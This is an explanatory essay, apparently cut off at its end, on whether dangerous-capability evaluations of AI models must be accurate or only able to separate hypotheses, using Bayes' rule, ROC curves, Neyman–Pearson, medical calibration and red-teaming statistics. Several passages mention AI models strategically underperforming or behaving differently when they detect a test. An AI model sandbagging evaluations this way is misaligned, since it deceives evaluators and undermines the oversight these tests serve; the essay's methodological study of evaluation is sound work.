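# Must dangerous-capability evaluations be accurate, or only able to tell hypotheses apart?

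## What dangerous-capability tests are asked to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Companies run these evaluations on new models before release, and government institutes and independent groups run their own. They focus on large-scale harms from biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that escape human control. Most of the tests use safer tasks that evaluators hope resemble the dangerous one, because it would be unethical to ask a volunteer to make a real pathogen, for example. Evaluators then use the results to infer what the model could do in the dangerous task.

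That makes the results easy to doubt. A test may overstate or understate a model's skill. People disagree about whether such an error spoils the test, or whether the test can still reliably show if the model gives a would-be attacker real help.

These tests differ from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intended. A fully obedient model can still be dangerous if it obeys the wrong person.

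### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest and most common kind of test. The model answers multiple-choice or written questions on, say, virology, and software grades the answers, often using a second language model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of what developers publish about their models, found that question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading pulls evaluators towards skills a machine can easily score and away from the ones they care about.

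An agent task gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. Cybench, for example, is a set of hacking challenges, the hardest of which take people days. In expert red-teaming, specialists try by hand to get dangerous material out of a model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that these exercises usually stop once the material appears. That leaves open whether anyone could use it and whether a web search would have worked as well.

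Researchers address that question directly with human uplift studies, which typically assign people at random to work with or without the model and then compare how the two groups do. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials, with participant numbers ranging from under 20 to nearly 5,000 and a median of 110. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, estimates in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that an adequately large uplift study costs millions of dollars, while building a question set or other automated test costs tens to hundreds of thousands. Researchers might manage one such study a year but cannot run one for every new model, so they rely heavily on the cheaper tests.

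### Score, capability, uplift and risk

A headline announcing that a model "outperforms virologists" invites the reader to run four different things together.

A model's score is what it achieved on one set of tasks under one set of conditions. Its capability is what it could achieve with good elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out its best performance. The two can differ widely. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. For this reason, the position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* treats a benchmark result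 as an inference about capability, not a direct measurement of it.

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve with the model over what they can achieve without it. Vaccaro and colleagues write it as a ratio,

U = HAI / H,

where HAI is how well people perform with the AI model and H is how well they perform without it, using search engines and other ordinary tools. If 10 people in 100 complete a task unaided and 20 in 100 complete it with the model, U is 2. A value of 1 means the model made no difference. When nobody succeeds unaided, H is zero and the ratio runs to infinity, which the paper treats as a flag that the model has made possible something that was out of reach before.

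The ratio U does not show how high the success rates are. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% both give U = 5, but the second produces ten times as many successes.

A capable model does not automatically provide uplift. It may correctly diagnose an expert's failed experiment and still be of little use to a beginner. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on what it would take to convince decision-makers, gives two reasons: a layperson may not know what to ask, and may lack the hands-on skill to act on a good answer. An expert may also gain little, because they already knew the answer.

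Risk also depends on everything else that stands between a person and the harm. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, compares the resources a particular person or group already has to a ladder, and the point where a harmful outcome becomes feasible to a gate at some height. AI can add rungs by explaining uranium enrichment, for example, but it cannot supply centrifuges. A model can therefore give real uplift and, for practical purposes, leave the gate as far out of reach as before. Risk can also be high when uplift is low. A reader's comment on *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* imagines a trial in which most people succeed at making a virus both with and without the model. That would be alarming news about the risk, but the uplift would be close to nil, and extra safeguards on the model would probably do little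 to reduce the risk.

### Accuracy and discrimination

Accuracy is how close a reported score is to the true level of the capability it is said to measure. Discrimination is how well a test's results separate cases where one hypothesis is true from cases where the other is. In everyday speech, "a good test" can mean either, and the difference becomes clear only when a test is faulty.

Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees low, so it shows 35 for a healthy child at 37°C and 37 for a child with a fever of 39°C. The readings are still two degrees apart, so a nurse who knows about the fault can sort patients correctly by setting the threshold for fever at 36 on the display instead of 38. Without knowing about the fault, the nurse would keep the threshold at 38 and send the feverish child home.

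Now suppose a different thermometer never reads above 37. It is exactly right for every healthy child but cannot detect a fever. Question sets can fail in a similar way. When the questions become too easy, all the strong models score near full marks and the score no longer separates them. Evaluators call this saturation.

### Two views of what a test must do

On what may be called the discrimination view, a result counts as evidence whenever it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. The ratio of those two probabilities, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the evidence is. The score's distance from the truth does not matter in itself. This view is more a working habit among evaluators than a doctrine with a founding text. SecureBio comes close to it in an essay that describes automated tests as imperfect and often noisy estimators that can still pick up subtle differences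 between models when many are run together. The same essay lists many ways scores go wrong, so it does not support ignoring accuracy.

There is a good practical argument for this view. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on how developers should test, considers a model that is still far from dangerous. The developer can give it a strictly easier version of the real test. Any model that would reach the danger mark on the real test would also reach it on the easier one, so if a model falls short on the easier version, the developer knows it would fall short on the real test too and doesn't need to measure its exact level.

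The accuracy view starts from the decisions that depend on test results. Many developers have published safety frameworks, documents that commit them to particular safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability threshold. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Knowing that this year's model is more capable than last year's does not show whether either has crossed a threshold, and a score that understates a model's capability can leave a dangerous model without the safeguards its developer promised. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds many of these tests, wrote in a 2025 call for research proposals that commitments of this kind "rely on accurate AI evaluations", and that it doubted the field was mature enough to supply them. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* uses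 the same idea in its statistics, defining a capability as absent when the model's true success rate is below a fixed safety threshold.

Someone who holds the discrimination view can reply that "above the threshold" and "below the threshold" are two hypotheses, and that an evaluator who knows a test reads low can move the cut-off, as the nurse did. But a nurse can find out that a thermometer reads low by checking it against another, and evaluators have no comparable check for the gravest harms, because nobody will run the real task to see how well the safe substitute predicted it. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that performance on substitute tasks does not always carry over, and Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best.

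*The limits of black box evaluations two hypotheticals* argues that a test can tell two hypotheses apart only with the help of some theory about how the models work. It describes invented, admittedly unrealistic models that tests of outward behaviour could not distinguish from the models those tests are meant to catch. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much evaluators know about their own errors, and the thermometer example assumes they have that knowledge.

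According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Governments have begun to rely on the tests too. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists question sets, red-teaming and human uplift studies among the evaluations intended for each serious risk under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. A test that overstates danger also does harm, because restricting or delaying a harmless model costs its developer money and keeps a useful tool from everyone else.

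### Uplift for whom, at what, and by how much

Both views require a pair of hypotheses, and "the model gives uplift" and "it does not" are an incomplete pair unless the amount of uplift is specified. Vaccaro and colleagues quote developers' policies in which OpenAI commits to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, and Anthropic whether its models "significantly help" individuals deploy weapons of mass destruction. These phrases specify a kind of person and a kind of harm, but not how much help is meaningful or significant. A template framework from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is more specific about hacking. Its example of an unacceptable model is one that can carry out attacks on its own with the sophistication and scale of a national cyber operation, at no more than roughly the cost of hiring human specialists.

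The answer can depend on whose abilities are tested. SecureBio notes that a sound demonstration of uplift in novices may not persuade officials who are worried about partly trained people.

The measured effect can also depend on the task. CSIS reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect on completing the work at the bench. Because odds are the ratio of successes to failures, 4.7 times the odds would raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%, not 47%, and a rate of 50% to about 82%.

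Tests are also asked to show how large the effect is. In the list of past studies that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave a statistically significant uplift of 2.5 on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. The same paper suggests U = 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study might set out to detect. The trial is therefore good support for the claim that the model gives uplift, but not for the claim that it gives fivefold uplift. Uplift can also differ between tasks, so a model may have no single uplift figure. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a ratio of 1.5 for drafting such plans and 1.32 for a task about reconstructing a virus.

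*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* sketches what a nearly ideal trial might look like. Non-experts would each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. The hypothesis is still incomplete, because the essay leaves open who should count as a non-expert, which virus they should have to make, and whether 5% of them succeeding would be frightening enough to justify drastic action or whether it would take 50%.

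## When a biased score still separates two hypotheses

The thermometer that reads two degrees low is a simple case of a general result in statistics. An invented example with numbers makes it easier to see how far the result applies to AI models. Suppose that on a question set marked out of 100, models that give novices no uplift average 40, and models that give some specified amount of uplift average 60. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, so about two-thirds of models score within 8 points of their group's average.

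### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before running the test, an evaluator has some opinion about whether a new model gives uplift. Say she puts the chance at 20%, which as odds is 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is short when the belief takes the form of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are her odds before the result, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The new model scores 55, which is 5 points below the average for models with uplift and 15 points above the average for models without it. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at 55 gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.8, meaning that this score is about 4.8 times as likely with uplift as without it. Multiplying her prior odds of 0.25 by 4.8 gives posterior odds of about 1.2, or a probability of about 54%.

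The formula doesn't include the model's true capability or the gap between it and the score. If a fault in the grading software takes 15 points off every model's score, the new model scores 40 instead of 55. The two averages also drop, to 25 and 45, so the score keeps the same position relative to both curves. The likelihood ratio is still 4.8, and an evaluator who knows about the fault still arrives at 54%.

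An evaluator who doesn't know about the bias compares the score of 40 with the old averages, finds it about 23 times as likely without uplift as with it, and puts the chance of uplift at about 1%. She doesn't need an accurate score, but she needs to know what scores to expect under each hypothesis once the bias is included.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to attempts to draw harmful output from a model. Suppose a procedure succeeds on 90% of unsafe models. If it also succeeds on 90% of acceptable models, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome is no evidence either way. If it succeeds on only 10% of acceptable models, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If it succeeds on 85% of them, a failed attempt divides the odds by only 1.5, and even five independent failures in a row are slightly weaker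 evidence than one failure of the better procedure. These rates are also invented, but red-teamers often publish an attack success rate for real models. Kaur argues that this is the wrong figure to judge a procedure by, because it gives only one of the two rates.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

Evaluators usually turn scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 50 flags 89% of the models with uplift and wrongly flags 11% of those without it. Lowering the cut-off to 45 flags 97% of the models with uplift but raises the false-alarm rate to 27%. Raising it to 55 reduces the false-alarm rate to 3% but flags only 73% of those with uplift.

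Each cut-off gives one point on a graph, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of true cases caught on the vertical axis. Together the points form the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A useless test flags both groups at the same rate at every cut-off, so its curve is a straight diagonal line. The curve of a good test bends towards the top left corner, where the evaluator would catch every true case and raise no false alarms.

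The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces this to one number, which is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen model with uplift scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. Medical researchers call the same quantity the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it using pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not, as the proportion of pairs in which the patient who had the outcome had the higher predicted risk.

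For two bell curves of equal width, the AUC depends only on the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Statisticians write this separation as d′, pronounced "d-prime". Here d′ = 20/8 = 2.5, and

AUC = Φ(d′/√2) ≈ 0.96,

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The AUC depends only on which model in each pair scores higher, so it does not change when the evaluator rescales the scores and keeps them in order, for example by subtracting 15 from every score, halving it or taking its logarithm. The whole ROC curve stays the same, because for every old cut-off there is a new one that flags exactly the same models. Halving the scores also leaves d′ at 2.5, because the gap between the averages shrinks from 20 points to 10 and the standard deviation shrinks from 8 to 4. A test's scores can therefore all be wrong, with high scores further off than low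 ones, and still separate the two groups equally well.

The rescaling must be strictly increasing, meaning that a higher score always gets a higher new value. A ceiling breaks this condition because it gives different scores the same value. If the test recorded every score above 40 as 40, half the models without uplift and nearly all the models with it would tie for the top mark. With each tie counted as half a correct ordering, the AUC would fall to about 0.75.

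### When a single cut-off is the best rule

An evaluator doesn't have to use a cut-off. She could, for example, flag only scores between 50 and 70. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson proved which rule is best when each hypothesis specifies exactly how results will be distributed. Among all rules with the false-alarm rate the evaluator is willing to tolerate, the rule that flags the results with the highest likelihood ratios catches the most true cases. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

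The proof compares the true catches and false alarms that result from flagging each score. A score's likelihood ratio is the number of true catches it adds per false alarm. Suppose a rule flags every score with a likelihood ratio above 3, and we swap some of those scores for others it had left out, keeping the total number of false alarms the same. Each score we remove gave more than 3 catches per false alarm, and each one we add gives 3 or fewer, so the swap must reduce the number of true catches.

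Neyman and Pearson wanted "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare over many uses. They did not claim that such a rule reveals whether a particular hypothesis is true. They left the investigator to decide how to balance the two kinds of mistake, and compared this decision to a court's choice between convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty. Their approach needs no prior odds, yet it arrives at the same likelihood ratio as Bayes' rule.

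The lemma concerns likelihood ratios, and a cut-off on the score is equivalent to a cut-off on the likelihood ratio only if higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios. They do in the example, where each extra point multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.37. Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, studied families of distributions with this property. Bell curves with a fixed width form one such family. The number of tasks a model solves out of a fixed number follows a distribution from another, if every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Karlin and Rubin showed that for these families, under broad assumptions about how bad each mistake is, a decision-maker needs only cut-offs on the score. A choice between two actions needs one cut-off, so a choice between releasing a model, releasing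 it with safeguards and withholding it would need two.

An evaluator can set a cut-off without first deciding exactly how much uplift counts. Neyman and Pearson found that, for bell curves of equal width, the same rule is best against every higher average. An evaluator who tolerates 5% false alarms should therefore set the cut-off at about 53 whether models with uplift average 50, 60 or 70. The amount of uplift still determines how well the rule performs, so it catches 80% of models with uplift if they average 60, but only 35% if they average 50.

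Neyman and Pearson found that no single rule is best against every alternative when the spreads may differ as well. If the alternative has a wider spread than the hypothesis under test, the best rule flags results far out on either side.

Very low scores could be suspicious in an AI test too. As Kaur notes, models can strategically underperform when they detect that they are being tested. Suppose that a fifth of the models with uplift do this and average only 20, with the usual standard deviation of 8, while the rest still average 60. A score of 20 is then about four and a half times as likely to come from a model with uplift as from one without it. The cut-off of 50 would miss 28% of the models with uplift. Also flagging scores below 25 would halve that to 14% and raise the false-alarm rate only from 11% to 14%.

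### What different errors do to the example

Errors of similar size can harm a test to very different degrees. The table below compares three such errors with the original test. The last column gives the rate of missed cases when the cut-off is midway between the two averages. The false-alarm rate at that cut-off is equal to the rate of missed cases.

| Error in the scores | Average without uplift | Average with uplift | Standard deviation | d′ | AUC | Missed cases at the old cut-off of 50 | Missed cases at the midpoint |
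|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 11% | 11% |
| −15 for every model | 25 | 45 | 8 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 73% | 11% |
| −15 only when uplift is present | 40 | 45 | 8 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 73% | 38% |
| Unpredictable, standard deviation 12 | 40 | 60 | 14.4 | 1.39 | 0.84 | 24% | 24% |

Taking 15 points off every model's score is a shared error, and it does harm only if the evaluator leaves the cut-off at 50. She then misses 73% of the models with uplift and almost never raises a false alarm. If she moves the cut-off to 35, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate both return to 11%. A shared error that she knows about and adjusts for doesn't make her any worse at telling which models have uplift.

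A hypothesis-dependent error might take 15 points off only the models that give uplift. This could happen if clumsy prompting held back the strong models but not the weak ones. The two groups' averages would then be only 5 points apart. To bring missed cases back to 11%, the evaluator would have to lower the cut-off to 35, and she would then flag 73% of the models that give no uplift. In the original test, a score equal to the uplift group's average multiplied the odds that the model gives uplift by about 23. With this error, a score equal to that group's new average would multiply them by only 1.2. Knowing the size of the error doesn't help, because she would need to know whether the model gives uplift before she could decide whether to add the 15 points back.

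The old cut-off misses 73% of models with the capability whether the error is shared by all models or affects only those with uplift, so she cannot tell from the missed cases which error she has. Positive controls, which are models known to have the capability, are not enough alone because they average 45 in both cases. She also needs to test models known to lack the capability, which average 25 if the error is shared and 40 if it affects only models with uplift.

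Kaur asks evaluators to report both rates for this reason, and says that laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never publish how often their procedures succeed on them. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure, because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Even a good control can lead the evaluator to overestimate how well the procedure works, if the model under test behaves differently when it detects a test and the control does not.

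Some hypothesis-dependent errors make scores less accurate but make the test better at telling the groups apart. If generous grading added 10 points to the models with uplift and nothing to the others, the averages would be 40 and 70. The AUC would rise above 0.99, and the old cut-off would miss fewer than 1% of the models with uplift.

An unpredictable error widens both curves, which makes the groups harder to tell apart. Each model has its own error, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 12. Because the variances of independent sources add, the total standard deviation is √(8² + 12²), or about 14.4. The group averages are still right, but the evaluator now misses 24% of the models with uplift and wrongly flags 24% of the others. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. This unbiased test separates models less well than a test that scores every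 model 15 points too low.

Repeating the test may not help much. If the original standard deviation of 8 came entirely from chance differences between runs, averaging many runs would remove it, but each model's own error would remain and limit the AUC to about 0.88.

Adding similar questions has the same weakness. Kaur points out that many benchmarks contain large families of prompts built from a few templates, so a model tends to do well or badly on a whole family together. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on prompts in the same family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a benchmark of 1,000 prompts carries about as much information as 294 independent prompts.

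Measuring each model's own error would help more. If the evaluator could estimate that error to within a standard deviation of 6 and correct each score for it, the total standard deviation would fall to 10 and the AUC would rise to about 0.92.

Tests with the same AUC can also differ in ways that matter in practice. An unpredictable error with a standard deviation of 17 that affects only the models with uplift gives the same AUC of 0.84 as the error in the table. But with false alarms held to 1%, the test with this error catches 53% of the models with uplift, and the test in the table catches 17%. If the evaluator instead allows only 1% of the models with uplift to be missed, the test in the table is better, though both are nearly useless. The test in the table wrongly flags 83% of the other models, and the other test wrongly flags more than 99%. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for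 Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for reviewers of medical research, advises against using the C-statistic as the only measure of performance.

### Discrimination and calibration in medicine

Medical researchers have long distinguished these two qualities. They build models that predict, for example, a patient's chance of dying within a few years, then follow the patients to see what happens. A model discriminates well if it predicts higher risks for the patients who die than for those who survive. Its calibration, the nearest medical counterpart to accuracy, is good if the predicted risks match the observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% die.

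*A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives an extreme example in which a model predicts a risk of 7% for one patient and 1% for another, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly and gets the sevenfold ratio between their risks right, but the 7% figure would badly mislead a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

Milder versions occur in real data. *Predicting kidney replacement therapy, cardiovascular disease and all-cause mortality* tested an existing model, the Grams model, on Chinese patients with advanced kidney disease. The model's C-statistics for the three outcomes ranged from 0.656 to 0.720, which the study describes as moderate to good. The predicted risks were fairly accurate for dialysis or a transplant, except in high-risk patients, but too high for cardiovascular disease and especially for death. Yet the model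 was better at ranking patients by their risk of death than by their risk of cardiovascular disease.

Researchers can often correct a model's calibration without changing its discrimination. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* took models developed in populations with different rates of diabetes and adjusted the constant term in each logistic regression, the standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. This multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, as a change in the prior odds does in Bayes' rule. The patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so the C-statistic doesn't change.

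Some faults cannot be corrected with a constant. *Perioperative risk scores* describes models whose predictions are too extreme, such as close to 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome and close to 0% for a group in which 25% do. Pulling the predictions towards the middle fixes this and again preserves their order. The same article warns that a model may be wrong only for certain subgroups, which is more serious because a model that understates the risk for one group of patients can rank them below healthier patients from another.

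Doctors can make these repairs because they can see which of a large number of patients go on to have the outcome. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no such record for the gravest harms. They may have good reason to believe that one model is more dangerous than another and still be unable to turn the scores into trustworthy probabilities. They need those probabilities to apply a policy that requires action when the chance of uplift exceeds 10%, but not to apply one that gives the strictest safeguards to whichever models rank highest.

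### What re-scoring cannot restore

No calculation performed on a test result can add information about what produced it. This theorem from information theory, called the data-processing inequality, limits how much new question weights or a more sophisticated statistical model can improve a test that separates models poorly.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows why this holds for the ROC curve. Any rule an evaluator applies to a processed score is also a rule about the original result, because the processed score is calculated from that result. The lemma gives the best possible rule for the original result, so no rule based on the processed score can beat it. In the example where models with uplift lose 15 points, no transformation of the scores will raise the AUC above 0.67.

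Processing can easily lose information, though. Neyman and Pearson considered five measurements from a population with a known average, and asked whether its spread was larger than supposed. The best test measures how far the five values lie from the known average. A common alternative ignores the known average and measures how far the values lie from their own. With false alarms held to 1%, if the true spread is twice the supposed one, the best test misses the difference 42% of the time and the alternative 49%. If the true spread is three times the supposed one, they miss it 11% and 17% of the time.

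In AI testing, Kaur uses the inequality to argue that no relabelling, aggregation or reformatting can raise the maximum weight a result can carry. How much this constrains an evaluator depends on what she has kept. If she has only the total score, she is limited to the evidence in it. If she has the model's full answers, a better grader may find signs of skill that the first one missed, and Kaur accepts that a stricter judge who flags borderline answers can make an uninformative test informative. But if the model never attempted the task because it was poorly prompted, the answers don't contain the evidence, and she will have to run a new test.

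Accurate measurement would avoid much of this trouble, but it can take a lot of resources. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) defines a successful evaluation as one that estimates a capability to within a chosen error ε, with a chosen probability, for every model in some class. Such a test can also distinguish any two capability levels that differ by more than 2ε. If every estimate is within 5 points of the truth, a model at 40 will score at most 45 and a model at 60 will score at least 55. But a test that distinguishes two levels need not be accurate, as the shared error of 15 points shows.

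Wu and colleagues also prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², so cutting the error ε from 10 percentage points to 1 takes about a hundred times as many queries. This favours the discrimination view when the two hypotheses are far apart, because the evaluator can separate them with a fairly rough measurement. When they are close together, she needs nearly as much precision to tell them apart as to measure the capability itself.

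Some hypotheses are beyond either approach. Wu and colleagues consider claims that a model is correct on every task in a large family, such as every possible addition. A flawed model may fail only on a small set of tasks that nobody happens to test. They prove that, for a broad class of models, the number of queries needed to tell a perfect model from a slightly flawed one can grow roughly exponentially with input length. The two models are likely to give identical answers on any feasible test, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 and the evaluator has no error to correct. The proof does not apply to claims about average performance on randomly chosen tasks, which ordinary sampling can settle. It is therefore a greater obstacle to showing that a model never gives dangerous help than to showing that it usually does.

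## Why a low score and a high score carry different weight

A test is often good for ruling a danger out (showing that it is absent) but poor for ruling it in (showing that it is present). For example, a child who can't add two-digit numbers almost certainly can't do calculus, but most children who can add them can't do calculus either.

Luca Righetti, an AI policy researcher, made this point about AI models in his 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*. He imagines a company head who wants to know whether a new model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon. Leading models had already matched biology PhD students on questions that a search engine can't easily answer, but making anything in biology also requires adapting instructions to a particular laboratory and working out why an experiment failed. So the company turns to a test of troubleshooting. When the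 start-up FutureHouse ran one, the models did much worse than PhD researchers. Righetti thinks the company could then release its model with some relief, since a model that can't fix a failed experiment probably won't be much use to a terrorist.

The company would learn much less from a pass than from a fail. Even if a model helped beginners make a mild cold virus in a real laboratory, a sceptic could object that smallpox takes more skill to assemble. The sceptic could add that a terrorist might have to work in a garage without professional equipment, or might fail to get the materials or plan the attack. Righetti calls this asymmetry a "weird one-directionality".

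Companies replace each test that models pass with a slightly harder one. He worries that they could run out of tests while decision-makers still think the evidence is too weak to justify something as costly as pausing development. He would rather agree in advance on a test so realistic that a pass would clearly justify costly action. His candidate is the trial that gives each participant $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory.

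Readers objected in the comments that evaluators need several levels of test for several levels of danger, and that a beginner's clumsiness offers little protection. The commenter who made the second point had learned to use a pipette in high school, and pointed out that people with radical beliefs can also have science degrees, or could hire an instructor by pretending to run a job-training course. This weakens the reassurance that Righetti's ideal trial could give. If complete beginners succeeded with a model's help, that would be strong evidence of danger, but if they all failed, the model might still be enough for someone with a month's experience in a laboratory. A very hard test can therefore be as one-sided as a very easy one, which is informative mainly when the model fails.

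### The two likelihood ratios of one test

A low score can be much stronger evidence that a model is harmless than a high score is that it is dangerous. Suppose a test has only two results, low and high, and dangerous models score low 2% of the time while harmless models score low 60% of the time. A low score is then 30 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Dangerous models score high 98% of the time and harmless models 40%, so a high score is only 2.45 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

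An evaluator who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous would lower that estimate to 0.8% after a low score and raise it to 38% after a high score. Even after the high score, she would think the model more likely harmless than dangerous.

Now suppose models improve until nearly every new one scores high, whether or not it is dangerous. The table shows two ways this could happen.

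| State of the test | Dangerous models scoring low | Harmless models scoring low | Low score favours "harmless" by | High score favours "dangerous" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2% | 60% | 30 to 1 | 2.45 to 1 |
| Nearly all models score high, and the remaining low scores are mostly accidents | 2% | 5% | 2.5 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| Nearly all models score high, and dangerous ones almost never score low | 0.2% | 5% | 25 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

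A high score becomes almost uninformative in both cases, and would raise the evaluator's estimate that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 21%. A low score may become uninformative too, if dangerous models still occasionally score low because of a software crash or a misread instruction. Even if a low score remains informative, it rarely helps, because at least 95% of harmless models no longer score low.

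The cut-off matters as well as the difficulty of the test. In the earlier example with two bell curves, centred on 40 and 60, a score below 45 favours "no uplift" by about 24 to 1, and a score above 45 favours "uplift" by only 3.6 to 1. With the cut-off at 55, a score above it favours "uplift" by about 24 to 1, and a score below it favours "no uplift" by only 3.6 to 1. Raising the cut-off can therefore turn a test that rules danger out into one that rules it in, but only if harmless models fall short of the higher mark. On an easy test they get full marks too, so the evaluator needs harder questions.

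Developers seldom publish what they would conclude from each range of scores. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard that Righetti co-wrote, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask them to do so and to disclose whether they chose the ranges before running the test. Their sample report describes a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence against expert-level skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping at a real laboratory bench. It treats a score of 60% or more as only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and does further testing.

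### How much a clean result is worth

A null result is one in which a test looks for something dangerous and finds nothing. Kaur gives a formula for its weight. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial draws harmful output from a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. A trial finds nothing with probability 1 − q₁ in the risky case and 1 − q₀ in the acceptable one. After n independent trials that all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

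[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The closer this is to 0, the more strongly the clean result favours "acceptable".

Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts. If a risky model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one to 0.05%, the risky model has a 59% chance of completing all 520 without a harmful response, and the acceptable one has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.77, so a clean result would lower a 20% probability that the model is risky only to 16%. The benchmark is much more useful if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, because 458 clean prompts are then enough to divide the odds that the model is risky by ten. The same change takes 4,602 prompts at 0.1% and 0.05%, and 46,049 at 0.01% and 0.005%. A clean result is therefore weakest as evidence about rare failures, even though one rare failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

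If the risky model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts, a test that finds a harmful response can still be evidence that a model is acceptable. One harmful response in 520 prompts favours the acceptable model by nearly 7 to 1, because the risky model would give about five on average.

Adding prompts is also an inefficient way to gather evidence. The red-teaming procedure described earlier succeeds on 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failure is about as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the procedure instead succeeded on 85% of acceptable models, one failure would be equivalent to only about 810 clean prompts. Kaur warns that a trial means the entire campaign. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt, and an evaluator who counts a hundred will greatly overstate the evidence.

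Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and Kaur does not claim any new mathematics. The main calculation is elementary and goes back to a 1983 medical article. The harm rates are assumptions, which Kaur calls defensible but not authoritative.

The formula also describes how often a model produces harmful output, not whether it can do a dangerous task at all. If a model gives harmful answers to one prompt in a thousand, each extra prompt is another chance for it to do so and therefore adds some evidence. Failures of capability, however, often share a cause. If the evaluators forgot to give the model a tool it needs, it will fail the thousandth task for the same reason as the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a fault makes a dangerous model fail every task. Then a complete failure favours "harmless" over "dangerous" by at most 10 to 1, however many tasks the evaluators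 add.

When the question is whether a model can do something, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur points out that if a procedure has a 1% chance of producing a false success, a reproducible success favours "capable" by 100 to 1. Kaur treats a null result in this setting as almost no evidence, because a model that can produce a rare output usually won't.

### When failure is reassuring

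This looks like the opposite of Righetti's argument. Barnett and Thiergart disagree with him more directly. They hold that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, so passing a test proves that a model has a capability, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks one.

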